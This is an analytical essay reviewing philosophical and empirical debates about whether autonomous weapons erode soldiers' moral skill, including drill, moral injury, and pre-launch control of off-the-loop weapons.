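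They find the pattern in very different places. Late in the Second Boer War, the British army under Herbert Kitchener hunted guerrillas in drives organised like a sporting shoot. It measured its success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded, and cleared the countryside of civilians who might have supplied the enemy. In the Nazi camps, coloured triangles on uniforms sorted prisoners into groups such as political prisoners, Jews, homosexuals and Jehovah's Witnesses. In Vietnam, Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive serving as defense secretary, ran the war by numbers, above all the "body count", and many soldiers came to see anyone in loose black clothes as a possible enemy.

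The most recent case is the American drone programme. Officials first justified it as a way to kill confirmed terrorists at the highest level, but the standards slipped as strikes became routine. One intelligence source said that analysts called a hunted man a "selector" and stopped using his name. Barack Obama later said that the machinery had become too easy to use, and that he had to remind those involved that "this isn't target practice".

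Renic and Schwarz explain these cases with the work of Herbert Kelman, a psychologist who asked in 1973 how people lose their usual inhibitions against violence:

- **Authorization.** Someone in authority orders or approves the killing, so the people who do it feel that the decision is no longer theirs.
- **Routinization.** The organisation splits the killing into small tasks. People concentrate on the details and meet fewer moments at which a moral question could come up.
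- **Dehumanization.** The killers stop seeing their victims as people to whom moral rules apply. Kelman thought that the killers lose something too, because they no longer act on their own values.

Autonomous weapons could encourage all of these. Operators may defer to the machine as they would to a superior. The people who design, program and launch it each handle only a small part of the attack. The weapon itself processes its target only as sensor data and probabilities, not as a person. Kelman's description of routine also fits much drill, since soldiers who concentrate on their footwork and their sector of the room have less attention left for moral questions.

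Renic and Schwarz say they do not morally equate autonomous weapons with genocide. They use the extreme cases because the process is easier to see there. That is reasonable, but in every case people did the killing without autonomous weapons. The history therefore supports Vallor's concession that organisations can wear down moral judgement on their own, but it doesn't show whether handing the attack to a machine would make things worse.

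The choice of cases is also a problem, because Renic and Schwarz picked episodes that ended badly while accepting that plenty of systematic military activity is harmless. They would need a way to recognise the dangerous kind before the harm appears. In Vietnam, the pressure for a high body count probably caused much of the harm, and a commander can put that pressure on soldiers without any machine, or use a machine without it. Renic and Schwarz note in a footnote that dehumanisation in the drone programme worked mostly at the level of policy. Many accounts of the drone crews describe psychological strain and a feeling of intimacy with the people they watched. The drone case is therefore better evidence about the officials who chose the targets than about the operators who fired.

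### The de-skilled moral agent

In her own work on the "de-skilled moral agent", Schwarz adds a reason people might welcome losing moral skill. She takes it from Günther Anders, a German philosopher who thought that modern people feel ashamed beside their machines, because engineers can keep improving machines while humans stay much the same. On this view, people who feel inferior are glad to leave hard decisions to a computer. Schwarz also borrows the phrase "ethical muscle memory" from David Whetham's writing on military ethics education. The idea is that people find it easier to do the right thing when they have already worked through a similar problem. She argues that operators who see the world through screens and data don't encounter enough of it to maintain this memory.

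Schwarz's clearest example is the "ethical governor" that the roboticist Ronald Arkin developed with Patrick Ulam. This software checks a possible strike against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, then shows the operator whether it grants or denies permission to fire. The operator can click to see the reason, such as likely damage to cultural property. Two operators together can override the verdict by entering a key. Arkin and Ulam wanted to keep responsibility with the humans, but she thinks their design reduces ethics to following codes. If the system mistakes a soldier who is laying down his arms for a legitimate target, the governor will not warn anyone, and the operators will have little other information to judge by.

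Schwarz and Vallor both fear the decline of moral thought, but they disagree about how fast such thought is. Schwarz describes ethical thinking as slow, never quite finished and inherently opposed to speed. Vallor says that an expert sees what to do at once. If Schwarz is right, a soldier with half a second to decide at the door isn't thinking ethically, so replacing him with a machine takes no ethical thinking away. The two views are compatible if slow thinking in advance makes the quick judgement possible, which is roughly what Whetham means by muscle memory. But then soldiers can do part of the training in a classroom, and Vallor's claim that people must practise on real decisions seems too strong.

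### Looking for the loss in recent wars

Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, combines Vallor's argument with Kelman's psychology and looks for signs of the process they describe in recent wars. Güneysu, a legal scholar at Anadolu University in Turkey, expects soldiers to slack off after a run of successes, treating the weapon as a seasoned veteran and seeing no point in checking its choices. He expects new recruits to then learn the job at that lower moral standard. He worries less about individual violations of the law of war than about military virtues surviving in name only.

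Güneysu's first case is the American "signature strike", in which drone crews in Pakistan and Afghanistan attacked groups of men whose behaviour matched a pattern associated with terrorism. The crews often didn't know who the men were. Humans made the final decision, usually with several people watching the video from different places, but they still hit weddings and other peaceful gatherings. Güneysu concludes that weapons with less human involvement will do worse.

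That conclusion doesn't follow from the case alone, since someone who thinks people are bad at this work could use the same failures to argue for better machines. The case also provides little evidence of deskilling. Güneysu doesn't compare the crews' judgement before and after they began to rely on pattern analysis, so their moral skill may have been intact when they made bad decisions.

Güneysu's second case is the conduct of Israeli forces in Gaza after October 2023. He relies on reports by the journalist Yuval Abraham about software called the Gospel and Lavender, which generated targets for the army. According to one of Abraham's sources, officers spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to check that he was male. Early in the war, the army had given officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. Güneysu also describes soldiers who ridiculed the dead, and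 others who filmed the demolition of a building as a birthday present for a colleague's two-year-old daughter. He sees early signs of moral deskilling in all this.

The 20-second checks are the most relevant evidence in his paper, but they fit Kelman's authorization better than Vallor's deskilling. An officer with excellent judgement might still approve a target if his superiors had told him he needn't look further. The approvals also came in the first weeks of the war, while deskilling should take years. Güneysu doesn't show that the soldiers who filmed themselves had worked with the software. He names other possible causes, including the huge imbalance of power between the two sides, loose rules of engagement and the culture of the army. He accepts that only further research can establish how much of the dehumanisation comes from AI systems.

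### Whether the skill lives in soldiers or institutions

In *Tools of war and virtue* (2023), Sigurd Hovd of the Peace Research Institute Oslo disputes the claim that automation removes the practice on which moral skill depends. He is answering a 2015 version of Vallor's argument, in which she says that soldiers can acquire military virtues only "in the actual practical context of war". Hovd replies that this makes military courage different from ordinary courage. If the two are the same virtue in different settings, a decent person who moves to a job behind a screen has to learn some practical skills and get to know the situation, but doesn't have to build a character from nothing.

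Hovd gives two reasons to reject a separate military virtue. First, most soldiers see too little combat to form habits from it, so they must rely on something they brought with them. Second, if only people with experience of war could judge it, civilians would have no standing to oversee an army. Congress would be as unfit to supervise American generals as Vallor's inexperienced operators are to supervise their robots.

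Hovd illustrates the point with Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot and one of Vallor's own heroes. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed villagers at My Lai and a nearby hamlet in Vietnam. Thompson saw what was happening and landed between the soldiers and a group of fleeing civilians. Hovd traces his character to a Georgia family that valued discipline and denounced racism, his time as a boy scout, and his active membership of the Episcopal church. Hovd suggests that such a man could have supervised autonomous weapons as well.

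One remarkable man cannot settle the matter, especially as many other American soldiers must have had similar families and churches. But the massacre raises a difficulty for Vallor that Hovd doesn't press. The men who did the killing were also in the practical context of war, and it did not give them moral skill. Repeated practice can make people cruel as easily as kind. Vallor does say that learners need good examples and correction from experts, and without these an army might be better off if its soldiers had less practice.

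Vallor could reply to Hovd by drawing on her earlier paper, from 2013, which requires only that supervisors have made decisions of the same "or a similar kind" and doesn't say how similar. Hovd's objections apply in full if only decisions about killing count. But if the hard choices of police officers or surgeons also count, many people would still get the necessary practice despite automation, and armies could recruit them.

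Hovd still thinks ethical deskilling is a real danger, but he locates it in institutions. A soldier's good conduct depends partly on roles, rules and chains of command, much as a basketball player's skill depends on the rules of the game. When the NBA widened the lane near the basket in 1951, tall stars such as George Mikan became less dominant, although their own abilities had not changed. Similarly, officers can become worse at their jobs without any change in character, because a new weapon has changed what their army can do.

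Hovd worries most about scale. An army that needs no operator for each weapon can kill far more people just by buying more weapons. He sees an early version of this in the drone war. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under Obama, argued that nothing about drones as such was unlawful and that the United States had targeted enemy leaders from the air before. Hovd objects that looking at the technology "per se" hides the combined effects of many strikes, including the effects on civilians who live for years under armed aircraft. A drone pilot may not see these combined effects, but military leaders are responsible for them, so Hovd thinks the deskilling is most likely among the leaders.

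Hovd also rejects the value Vallor places on the skill itself. He sees little wrong with moving moral knowledge out of soldiers' heads and into procedures or the design of a weapon, as long as the institution as a whole keeps it. His view calls for different remedies, such as better oversight and someone assigned to track the total harm. But procedures can fail. At My Lai, the chain of command had sent the soldiers in, and it took a person with his own judgement to see that the operation had become a massacre.

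### Whether "deskilling" is the right word

Guha and Galliott (2023), in *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, take the question seriously but doubt that deskilling, the concept Vallor and others use to frame it, is adequate or even appropriate. Their objection challenges the extension of the deskilling argument from factories to armies. Hovd's reading of Braverman suggests one reason for doubt. On that reading, Braverman was mainly describing how workers lost control over production to their employers, which could happen without a society losing any of its skills, whereas Vallor's argument requires the skill itself to disappear.

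They also complain that writers on the subject confuse "the warrior" with "the soldier". The distinction matters for Vallor's argument, which starts from the virtues that military practice is supposed to build. A remote supervisor gets no practice at being a warrior, if that means someone who proves himself in personal combat, but may get quite a lot at being a soldier, if that means a disciplined member of an organisation that serves a state. A writer who confuses the two could mistake the end of an old heroic ideal for the end of moral judgement.

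Their remaining objection is that the fear rests on a highly speculative picture of autonomous weapons, and that machines may never take over the relevant decisions. Güneysu replies that deskilling is well documented in civilian work such as nursing, so we should expect it in armies too. The ethicist Nigel Biggar thinks that soldiers will become "differently skilled", but Güneysu answers that a lower level of skill is still a loss. However, the nursing research is about professional skill in general, and the critics doubt that moral judgement fades in the same way. Reports of target-generating software in Gaza make Vallor's picture less speculative than it was in 2013, at least for the choice of targets.

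### Fighting without risk

Part of the fear about lost virtue concerns soldiers' physical safety more than automation. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2013 that drone pilots thousands of kilometres from the fighting have little use for the traditional martial virtues. Because they face no physical danger, he said, they need no physical courage and cannot show loyalty in the usual sense of bearing risks for their comrades. He also doubted that a video screen could convey enough of a person's humanity for genuine mercy. Others, such as Marcus Schulzke, concluded that soldiers in such safe conditions should rely more on rules, which are easier to apply consistently and to check afterwards.

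Rebera and Wood think both conclusions go too far. Soldiers far from danger can still fear disgrace or letting down their comrades, and need moral courage to act well. Rules need interpretation, and interpreting them well in a hard case takes much the same judgement as virtue does. On their view, the real change is that safe soldiers have more time and a clearer head, so we can expect them to make better moral decisions than soldiers under fire. This weakens the idea that distance by itself takes away moral practice, since a safe operator may have more opportunity to deliberate than the soldier at the door.

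The best example for this argument comes from Ukraine. In 2023 Ukrainian pilots were using drones to hunt Ruslan Anitin, a Russian draftee, through his trenches when he raised his hands and begged for his life. The pilots suspected a trick but held off. Officers of the 92nd Mechanized Brigade conferred briefly and ordered them to take him prisoner, and a drone guided him to the Ukrainian lines. One pilot said that he felt sorry for Anitin even though he was an enemy who had killed "our boys". The pilots had seen enough on their screens to show mercy, but they were flying the drones themselves and had to decide what to do about him. If the drones had been choosing and attacking targets with nobody watching, Anitin's plea would have given no one any practice in mercy.

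## The case that drilled soldiers have little deliberation left to lose

The Ukrainian pilots who spared Ruslan Anitin had time to ask their officers what to do. An infantryman in a firefight rarely has that time, and armies drill him so that he can act without it. Some sceptics conclude that critics of autonomous weapons are defending deliberation that training has already removed, because drilled soldiers hardly deliberate when they kill. Others complain that soldiers deliberate badly. Writers tend to conflate the two complaints, but only the first implies that soldiers have little deliberation to lose, since a soldier who deliberates badly may still sometimes stop in time.

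### From trained reflexes to trained decisions

*Affect, agency and responsibility* (Protevi, 2008), a philosopher's study of American infantry training in the Vietnam era, makes the boldest claim that deliberation is missing. Protevi argues that the training made the group, rather than the individual soldier, the agent that could kill. Each soldier supplied trained reflexes, and the group triggered them. Suppose a patrol sees a figure at the edge of a wood. The man in front fires because the shape looks like the targets he trained on, and the others fire because he did. The patrol has then killed someone without any of its members deliberating about whether to.

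According to Protevi's *Managing the act of killing* (2014), instructors produced these reflexes partly by replacing bullseyes on the range with human-shaped figures. He links this kind of training with "free fire zones", areas where troops had broad permission to shoot. To train for cities and peacekeeping, armies use "shoot/no-shoot" simulators, which show both people who are a threat and people who are not. Trainees hold fire unless they recognise a threat. Protevi considers this a very quick decision, close to a reflex but a bit more sophisticated.

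His argument therefore supports the sceptic's case much more strongly for a free fire zone than for a room that may contain civilians. For such a room, soldiers need training like the simulator's, in which they practise holding fire. Later experiments on shooting decisions offer evidence about how well this training works.

*An Enactivist Critique of Protevi's Political Affect* disputes even the account of reflexes. Enactivists see feeling, perceiving and thinking as one activity of the whole living body, so they reject the idea that a reflex or a fit of rage can control the body while the person is absent. Protevi holds something close to that idea. He says that a soldier in extreme rage has no sense of control during the act, then "wakes up" to see the destruction he has caused. The paper replies that a person can be in control without consciously sensing it, much as a driver who remembers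 nothing of the last ten miles was still steering. That is fair, but it shows only that drilled fire might be under a soldier's control.

### Guilt for what a reflex did

Some soldiers who killed by reflex blamed themselves afterwards, even though people usually reserve such guilt for what someone consciously meant to do. Protevi calls this pattern "reflexive killing, but reflective guilt" and explains it by proto-empathetic identification, a bodily response to another person that doesn't depend on working out what that person feels. In his account, the sight of a dead man's wounds horrifies the soldier even if the army has taught him to think of the enemy as less than human, and he blames himself for the killing.

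*Military Leaders' Obligation to Justify Killing in War to their Soldiers* (2005) offers a different explanation. It accepts that reflexive training bypasses soldiers' moral autonomy, but defends the training because armies win battles by killing. Soldiers are likely to think about the killing later, though, and those who cannot justify it to themselves may suffer enormous guilt. The essay argues that leaders can help by explaining why the killing was right. If Protevi is correct, this may help less than the essay suggests, because the horror comes from seeing the body and not from lacking an argument.

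On either account, the soldier's guilt doesn't settle whether he could have stopped, because people also feel guilty about accidents they could not have prevented.

Soldiers' reflection after a killing counts against the idea that drill leaves them with no moral judgement to lose. A soldier who thinks over a killing that night may hesitate the next day, or tell his lieutenant that the squad is firing too soon. His deliberation comes too late for the person he killed but may still spare someone else, and anyone who looks only at the half-second before each shot will miss it. An army with autonomous weapons could keep some of this deliberation by having a person review every attack, though a reviewer who never saw the bodies may feel less need to change anything.

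### Marshall's figures and what survives of them

The popular belief that drill overcomes a natural reluctance to kill owes much to S. L. A. Marshall, an American military historian. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he claimed that only 15 to 20 per cent of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in combat. McKinnie, who wrote a thesis on how the U.S. military trained soldiers to kill more efficiently, credits the book with persuading the government and the military that they needed better combat psychology.

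Dave Grossman, a retired Army psychologist, built on Marshall's claim in *On Killing* (1996). He thinks about 98 per cent of people have a strong inhibition against killing at close range, and that the Army overcame it through conditioning. Instead of firing slowly at distant bullseyes, soldiers practised quick shots at human silhouettes that appeared at varying distances, until hitting them became almost automatic. The Army also spread responsibility for killing across the group and onto the officer who gave the order. By the Vietnam War, Grossman says, about 90 per cent of American soldiers fired. The reference article *Aggression and Violence* gives a similar account and warns that conditioning against so strong a resistance has "enormous potential for psychological backlash".

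If this history is right, the U.S. Army had automated much of its soldiers' killing by the 1960s. But historians have attacked Marshall's ratio, on which the history rests. Roger Spiller, of the Army's own Combat Studies Institute, argued in 1988 that Marshall had not done the research behind it. The "systematic collection of data", he wrote, "appears to have been an invention". Robert Engen wrote in the *Canadian Military Journal* that the evidence can disprove the claim that soldiers do not fire. Grossman replied in the same journal that later studies and experience had borne out Marshall's findings, and that these had been a cornerstone of military and police training for over half a century. But the ratio's long use in training doesn't show that it is true, and training that makes people shoot faster may work for reasons unrelated to any inhibition.

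Even without Marshall's figures, American instructors did adopt human-shaped targets and drill faster shooting, and some soldiers in every war have held fire. But the size and cause of the change in firing rates are now doubtful. A rifleman may fail to fire because he is terrified, cannot see anybody or has orders to save ammunition. The sociologist Randall Collins, on whom Protevi also draws, lists the fear of getting hurt alongside the fear of killing. Even reliable figures from both wars would not prove that training made the difference, because rifles, terrain and tactics changed too. A count of the soldiers who fired also would not show how many of them had thought first.

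Some of the psychiatric evidence is also weak. Theodore Nadelson, a psychiatrist discussed in *The psychology of killing* (Jones, 2006), concluded that ordinary men became addicted to killing in Vietnam once training had overcome their initial resistance. He relied on 24 veterans, all with intractable psychiatric disorders, which is a poor basis for a claim about soldiers in general.

Doubts about Marshall's history weaken arguments made by critics of autonomous weapons as well as those made by sceptics. Critics rely on that history when they argue that people naturally shrink from killing and that machines would remove this protection.

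### Heller's tired recruit

Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* offers better evidence for the view that soldiers deliberate badly. Heller starts from an example that Human Rights Watch uses against autonomous weapons, in which a soldier comes across children playing with realistic toy guns while their mother looks on in fear. Human Rights Watch thinks a human soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, and hold fire. Heller replies that the soldier would have to read her expression correctly, see that the children are playing, infer that they are not fighters and lower his weapon in time. He then makes the case more realistic. The soldier is a terrified new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and recently saw a close friend die. The children are fifteen-year-old boys, and noisy fighting surrounds them. Heller thinks this soldier is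 very likely to make a serious mistake.

He supports this with several kinds of psychological evidence:

- **Mental shortcuts.** Psychologists believe that people make almost 95 per cent of their decisions by quick, intuitive thinking, and Heller expects the share to be higher in combat. Such thinking fails in predictable ways. In one set of experiments, operators of Patriot air-defence missiles relied more on misleading information about an aircraft if it reached them early.
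- **Fatigue and stress.** Army Rangers and Navy SEALs went through simulated combat with little sleep, harsh weather and hard exercise. Their attention, memory and reasoning suffered more than they would have from drunkenness or sedatives.
- **Anger.** Angry American soldiers were more likely than others to hit or kick non-combatants, abuse them verbally and damage property without need.
- **Group pressure.** Members of close groups under threat tend to seek agreement and neglect other explanations.

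Heller thinks training does little to reduce biases. Experienced naval air-defence officers showed the same biases as trainees, and research for the U.S. Army and Canada's defence department found no general way to eliminate them.

This is strong evidence against the ideal soldier some critics imagine. However, several of Heller's most striking cases involve failures of surveillance and planning rather than drilled soldiers with half a second to act. In 2015, American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan after taking its arches as confirmation that it was a Taliban base, although arches are common in the region. In 2021, they killed ten civilians in Afghanistan, including seven children, because the car they targeted was the make and model they expected in a suicide attack. These failures are a problem for Heller, who wants to move the important decisions to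 people who have more time before an attack.

Heller also cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, although another estimate for Afghanistan is 50 per cent. He argues from the higher figure that compassion cannot prevent most civilian deaths, because a soldier who mistakes a civilian for a fighter sees no reason to spare him. That is right about compassion, but a soldier can also stop because he looks again and sees that what he took for a gun is a telephone. A high rate of misidentification means that soldiers often fail to correct their mistakes, but also that an effective opportunity to stop could save many people.

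His figure for how many soldiers hold back is less reliable. He writes that nearly 90 per cent of soldiers will kill in combat when they may lawfully do so, but the statistic behind this, which Grossman also gives, is the share of soldiers in Vietnam who shot at the enemy. Those who shot did not necessarily kill, and the 90 per cent includes soldiers who fired at one enemy and spared another.

### Arkin and the survey from Iraq

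Ronald Arkin, the roboticist behind the "ethical governor", made a related argument in 2009. According to Schieman's *LAWS and the Law* (2024), Arkin said that robots would be worth building if they followed the laws of war more consistently than soldiers do, even if they were imperfect. He pointed to a U.S. Army mental health survey of soldiers who had served in Iraq, which found troubling attitudes towards Iraqi civilians, including tolerance of abuse and torture. Arkin argued that robots would feel no anger or frustration, and that armies could program them to take more care over the risk to civilians.

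The survey supports the complaint that soldiers judge badly, and so suggests that they are a low standard to beat, but it leaves open whether drill has removed their judgement. A soldier filling in a questionnaire is not under fire or acting from drill. If he approves of torture when he has time to think, he is using his moral judgement badly rather than lacking the chance to use it. The survey also measures only attitudes, and some soldiers who say that torture is acceptable will never torture anyone.

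Schieman, who teaches at West Point, replies that soldiers who break the law can nearly always understand what it requires of them. He thought machines could not yet do this, though he conceded that they might learn to. A soldier's understanding does not help the victim of a war crime if the soldier ignores it, but it still has practical value because an officer can appeal to it, a court can hold the soldier responsible for ignoring it, and the soldier may act on it next time.

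### Sparing soldiers the killing

Soldiers may suffer moral injury from killings they barely had time to think about, which would give armies a reason to take them out of the killing. Moral injury is the lasting psychological damage that people can suffer when they do, witness or fail to prevent something they believe is wrong. It overlaps with post-traumatic stress disorder, but it centres on guilt, shame and loss of trust, whereas the disorder has more to do with fear and flashbacks.

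The philosopher Erich Riesen sets out the argument in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA. He begins with Bradley Strawser's principle that a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death, which Strawser used to defend the use of drones in just wars. Riesen extends the principle to moral and psychological risk. He concludes that armies have strong reasons to use autonomous weapons once these follow the laws of war as well as the average remotely piloted system does.

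Riesen also thinks it better to spread blame than to put it all on one person. He imagines a doubtful drone strike that either a single commander or a panel of eleven could approve. If the strike is wrong, he would rather the panel bore the blame, because each additional unit of blame hurts a person more than the one before. If, for illustration, the harm grew with the square of the blame, a commander who bore eleven units would suffer 121 units of harm, while eleven people who bore one unit each would suffer 11 in total. Autonomous weapons would similarly spread the blame among designers, testers, regulators and commanders.

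People who feel less responsible may kill more readily, as Herbert Kelman's work on authorization and routine suggests. Riesen accepts that this could happen with drone pilots, but says that spreading responsibility cannot change how a machine behaves. Spreading responsibility could still change how people decide where to send the machine and how many mistakes to tolerate.

The relief might also be smaller than he expects. A paper on guilt in History in Focus notes that most soldiers who collapsed had never killed anyone. Autonomous weapons could still spare soldiers many other horrors by keeping them away from the front, but so could other remote weapons.

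In *A Taste of Armageddon*, Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar approach moral injury through virtue ethics. They treat it as a deterioration of character that just societies have a duty to prevent, and ask whether armies must therefore replace soldiers with machines. They weigh it against moral deskilling, another deterioration of character and the danger that concerned Vallor. They conclude that replacing soldiers would involve problematic trade-offs for military virtue.

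If drilled soldiers get almost no practice in moral judgement, replacing them with autonomous weapons sacrifices little skill and spares them a good deal of pain. But a soldier who suffers moral injury has a working sense of right and wrong, or he would not feel that he had betrayed it. The sceptic therefore can't easily claim both that drill has removed soldiers' moral judgement and that they need protection from moral injury.

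### Whether operators would escape the guilt

In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025), a U.S. Navy officer, doubts that machines would take the burden away. He argues that operators may become morally "enmeshed" with their weapons and feel responsible for what the weapons do, and he gives three reasons.

He takes one from Bruno Latour, a French philosopher who thought that a person and a tool can act as a single unit. Latour said that when a chimpanzee uses a stick to get a banana, the chimp and the stick "reach" it together. Similarly, a Marine doesn't blame the rifle for the shot. But the comparison doesn't settle the hardest part of the question, because a Marine aims the rifle at someone in particular, while the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know whom it will attack.

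Alexander also describes bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan who named their robots, mourned them when they were destroyed and, in rare cases, risked their own lives to save them. This shows that soldiers can become attached to machines, but not that they would feel guilty about what a machine did. Those robots also handled bombs rather than killing people.

His best argument is about moral luck, the way we judge people, and they judge themselves, for things partly outside their control. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people should not blame him, but we would find it strange if he felt nothing. An operator who launches a weapon that kills a family might feel much the same. Protevi's soldiers make this more plausible, since they took on guilt for killings over which they had little conscious control.

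Nobody yet has good evidence on how operators of autonomous weapons will feel. Alexander relies on studies of drone crews, some of which found that crews had psychiatric problems about as often as pilots of manned aircraft, or more often. Heller cites studies in which drone operators had far lower rates of post-traumatic stress disorder than soldiers in close combat. These findings are compatible because they compare drone crews with different groups. Together they suggest that replacing an infantryman might spare someone a lot of psychological harm, while replacing a pilot might not. But drone crews choose their targets and fire at them, so we can learn little from these studies about people who do neither.

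### What rare restraint might prevent

The main reply to the sceptic is that although drilled soldiers seldom deliberate and often do it badly, the few occasions on which they stop to do so may prevent the worst outcomes. A smoke alarm is similarly worth keeping even though it rarely sounds and most of its alarms are false. To rebut this reply, the sceptic must show either that soldiers' restraint also fails in the gravest cases, or that machines and the people who control them would prevent at least as many of those cases.

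Heller tries to show this from the number of soldiers who murder civilians, which he argues is so high that soldiers seem far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them. The inference doesn't work, because we can't work out how often soldiers refuse from the number of massacres alone. Soldiers who carry out an order to shoot villagers leave bodies for investigators to find, but there may be no record when a sergeant talks a lieutenant out of giving the order.

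The sceptic has a better argument from the causes of atrocities. *Deviant Cohesion and Unauthorized Atrocities*, a study of American forces in Vietnam, proposes that losing comrades makes soldiers want revenge, especially in units with strong personal bonds. Where discipline is also weak, atrocities that no commander authorised can become a regular practice. Machines do not grieve, so they would lack this motive. The theory also implies that discipline may prevent more of the worst acts than private conscience does, which would favour drill.

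But the theory is about atrocities that soldiers commit without orders. When superiors order a massacre, discipline makes it more likely, and someone has to be willing to disobey to stop it. Heller replies that programmers could build weapons that never attack anyone they identify as a civilian, whatever the order. This would protect against some war crimes, but a government that wanted a massacre could leave the restriction out, and even Arkin's design allows authorised people to override it.

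Machines could comply with the law more often than soldiers and still do more harm, because an average can hide a few very bad cases. Suppose soldiers carry out 10,000 attacks and break the law in 200 of them, killing one civilian each time. Machines carry out another 10,000 and break the law in only 100. In 99 of those they kill one civilian, but in the last they mistake a crowded shelter for a barracks and kill 300 people before anyone can intervene. The machines' compliance rate is 99 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for the soldiers, but they kill 399 civilians rather than 200.

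The machines could just as well have the better record, since soldiers commit massacres too. For someone who cares only about lives, total deaths would be a better measure than rates of compliance. But disasters are rare, so ordinary testing may not reveal them. If a weapon caused a disaster in three of every thousand attacks, a thousand independent trials would still have about a one in twenty chance of showing none, yet an army would expect thirty disasters in 10,000 attacks. Weapons that share software may also make the same mistake in many places at once, whereas a soldier who misreads a situation may be standing next to someone who reads it correctly.

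## The case that deliberation can be done before the weapon is launched

Once people launch a weapon they can't recall, they can't stop it from attacking a shelter it has mistaken for a barracks, so they can only prevent those deaths before launch. Wood argues that people keep control of an off-the-loop weapon if they decide beforehand where it may go, how long it may operate, what it carries and what it may attack. They deliberate in a planning room, where nobody is shooting at them and a lawyer can review the map.

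Wood is arguing against groups such as Human Rights Watch, which wants humans to control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations". He calls this a ban in disguise, because no off-the-loop weapon could meet the standard. It would also rule out defences that few people object to, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles without human approval. Wood argues only that a lack of control is not a good reason to reject all off-the-loop weapons, not that armies should use them.

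### Tanks, bulldozers and the time of day

Some of the limits Wood has in mind are physical. A weapon with a single grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Others are settings, such as a timer that switches the weapon off an hour after launch.

His main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to find large vehicles with powerful engines. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a big tractor. A user who knows this can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or send it over farmland at night, when enemy tanks may be out but farmers are probably not working. The weapon still cannot tell a big tractor from a tank, but it should encounter very few such tractors.

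The user can also change how the weapon picks targets. He might set it to attack only when all its sensors agree, add a camera where tanks and bulldozers are both likely, or upload a list of markings that identify objects it must not strike. He has to know both the weapon and the ground where it will be used. A tank on soft soil may cause hardly any vibration, so a weapon that needs a seismic reading might never attack there, and he would have to turn that sensor off.

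Deliberation before launch depends on what the user knows about the area. At harvest time some farmers work through the night, especially if rain is coming, and a user who hasn't thought of this could wrongly expect the fields to be empty. The length of the search matters too. If there is a 1 per cent chance each hour that a tractor drives into the area, independent of the other hours, a weapon that searches for a whole day has about a 21 per cent chance of meeting one. Wood accepts that precautions must become more extensive as the time and distance between release and impact grow.

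### Extending the will or handing it over

Wood calls a system "will-extending" if it carries out what its user has already decided and the user understands it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. Suppose an officer wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and launches a weapon that can do this. Every tank it hits is one she wanted hit, although she never saw it. If it hits a bulldozer despite her precautions, Wood thinks she was still in control of the weapon. He compares her to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians may be inside. The soldier controls his grenade even though he doesn't control exactly whom the blast will hurt.

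A "will-offloading" system leads people to hand over the decision itself. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets. Its users see the recommendation before they have formed their own view, which influences their later thinking, and they may trust it more than they trust themselves. Wood says people who simply defer to it have stopped making moral choices and become "cogs in a machine", even if they approve every strike. He thinks better design and training can make this less likely.

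By this standard, an officer who carefully plans an off-the-loop attack has more control than one who spends 20 seconds on each name that Lavender generates. But planning can also become a formality. If software proposes the grid square, the hours and the target list, and the officer just signs, she has left the decision to the software before the launch.

Wood doesn't discuss drill or trained action, even in the part of his paper on autonomy, action and will, but his remark about cogs raises the awkward question of whose will a drilled soldier acts on. A private who fires on cue because the Army trained him to might have offloaded his will onto the people who wrote the drill. Or the drill might extend his own will, because he learned it knowing what it was for.

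### Guidance control, tracking and tracing

Fischer and Ravizza, whose conditions for responsibility Schwarz also uses, offer a way to answer that question. In their theory, people are morally responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain that this takes two things:

- **Responsiveness to reasons.** The process in the person that leads to the action must be able to recognise strong reasons for acting differently, and to act on them in a wide enough range of cases. Someone with agoraphobia may know that he ought to go out and rescue a person in the street but be unable to make himself do it.
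- **Ownership.** The process must be the person's own. He has to see that it affects the world and that others may judge him for those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, but someone whom others have brainwashed may have an excuse.

Frankfurt asks whether a person is ready to intervene, whereas Fischer and Ravizza look at the process that actually produced the act. On their theory, a soldier has guidance control over a drilled shot if his training would have led him to hold fire on seeing a telephone, and if he accepts the training as his own. Soldiers who practised in a shoot/no-shoot simulator have a better claim to guidance control than soldiers who learned only to fire at any silhouette that popped up.

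Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to people who act through machines. Their **tracking** condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Suppose a commander would call off a strike if there were children at the target. The system must correctly detect whether children are there and act accordingly. A system that can't do this fails the condition even if no children happen to be at the target.

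Their **tracing** condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and realises that others may hold them responsible for it. The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control her car when she crashes, but we trace her responsibility back to her earlier choice to drink, knowing that she would drive. Tracing supports Wood's argument because it allows people to be responsible now for a choice they made earlier.

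Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that the robots of 2018 could satisfy tracking, because they thought such machines could not follow the reasoning that the laws of war require or adjust to everything that matters morally on a battlefield. Wood replies that we control many things that don't respond to moral reasons. He imagines setting his office thermostat on a day when he expects a colleague whose medical condition means she may fall ill if the room is cold. If he forgets to turn up the heat, he argues, he has been careless but hasn't lost control of the thermostat, even if he can change the setting only early in the morning. He adds that international law doesn't require weapons to respond to reasons, though it does require people to cancel some attacks.

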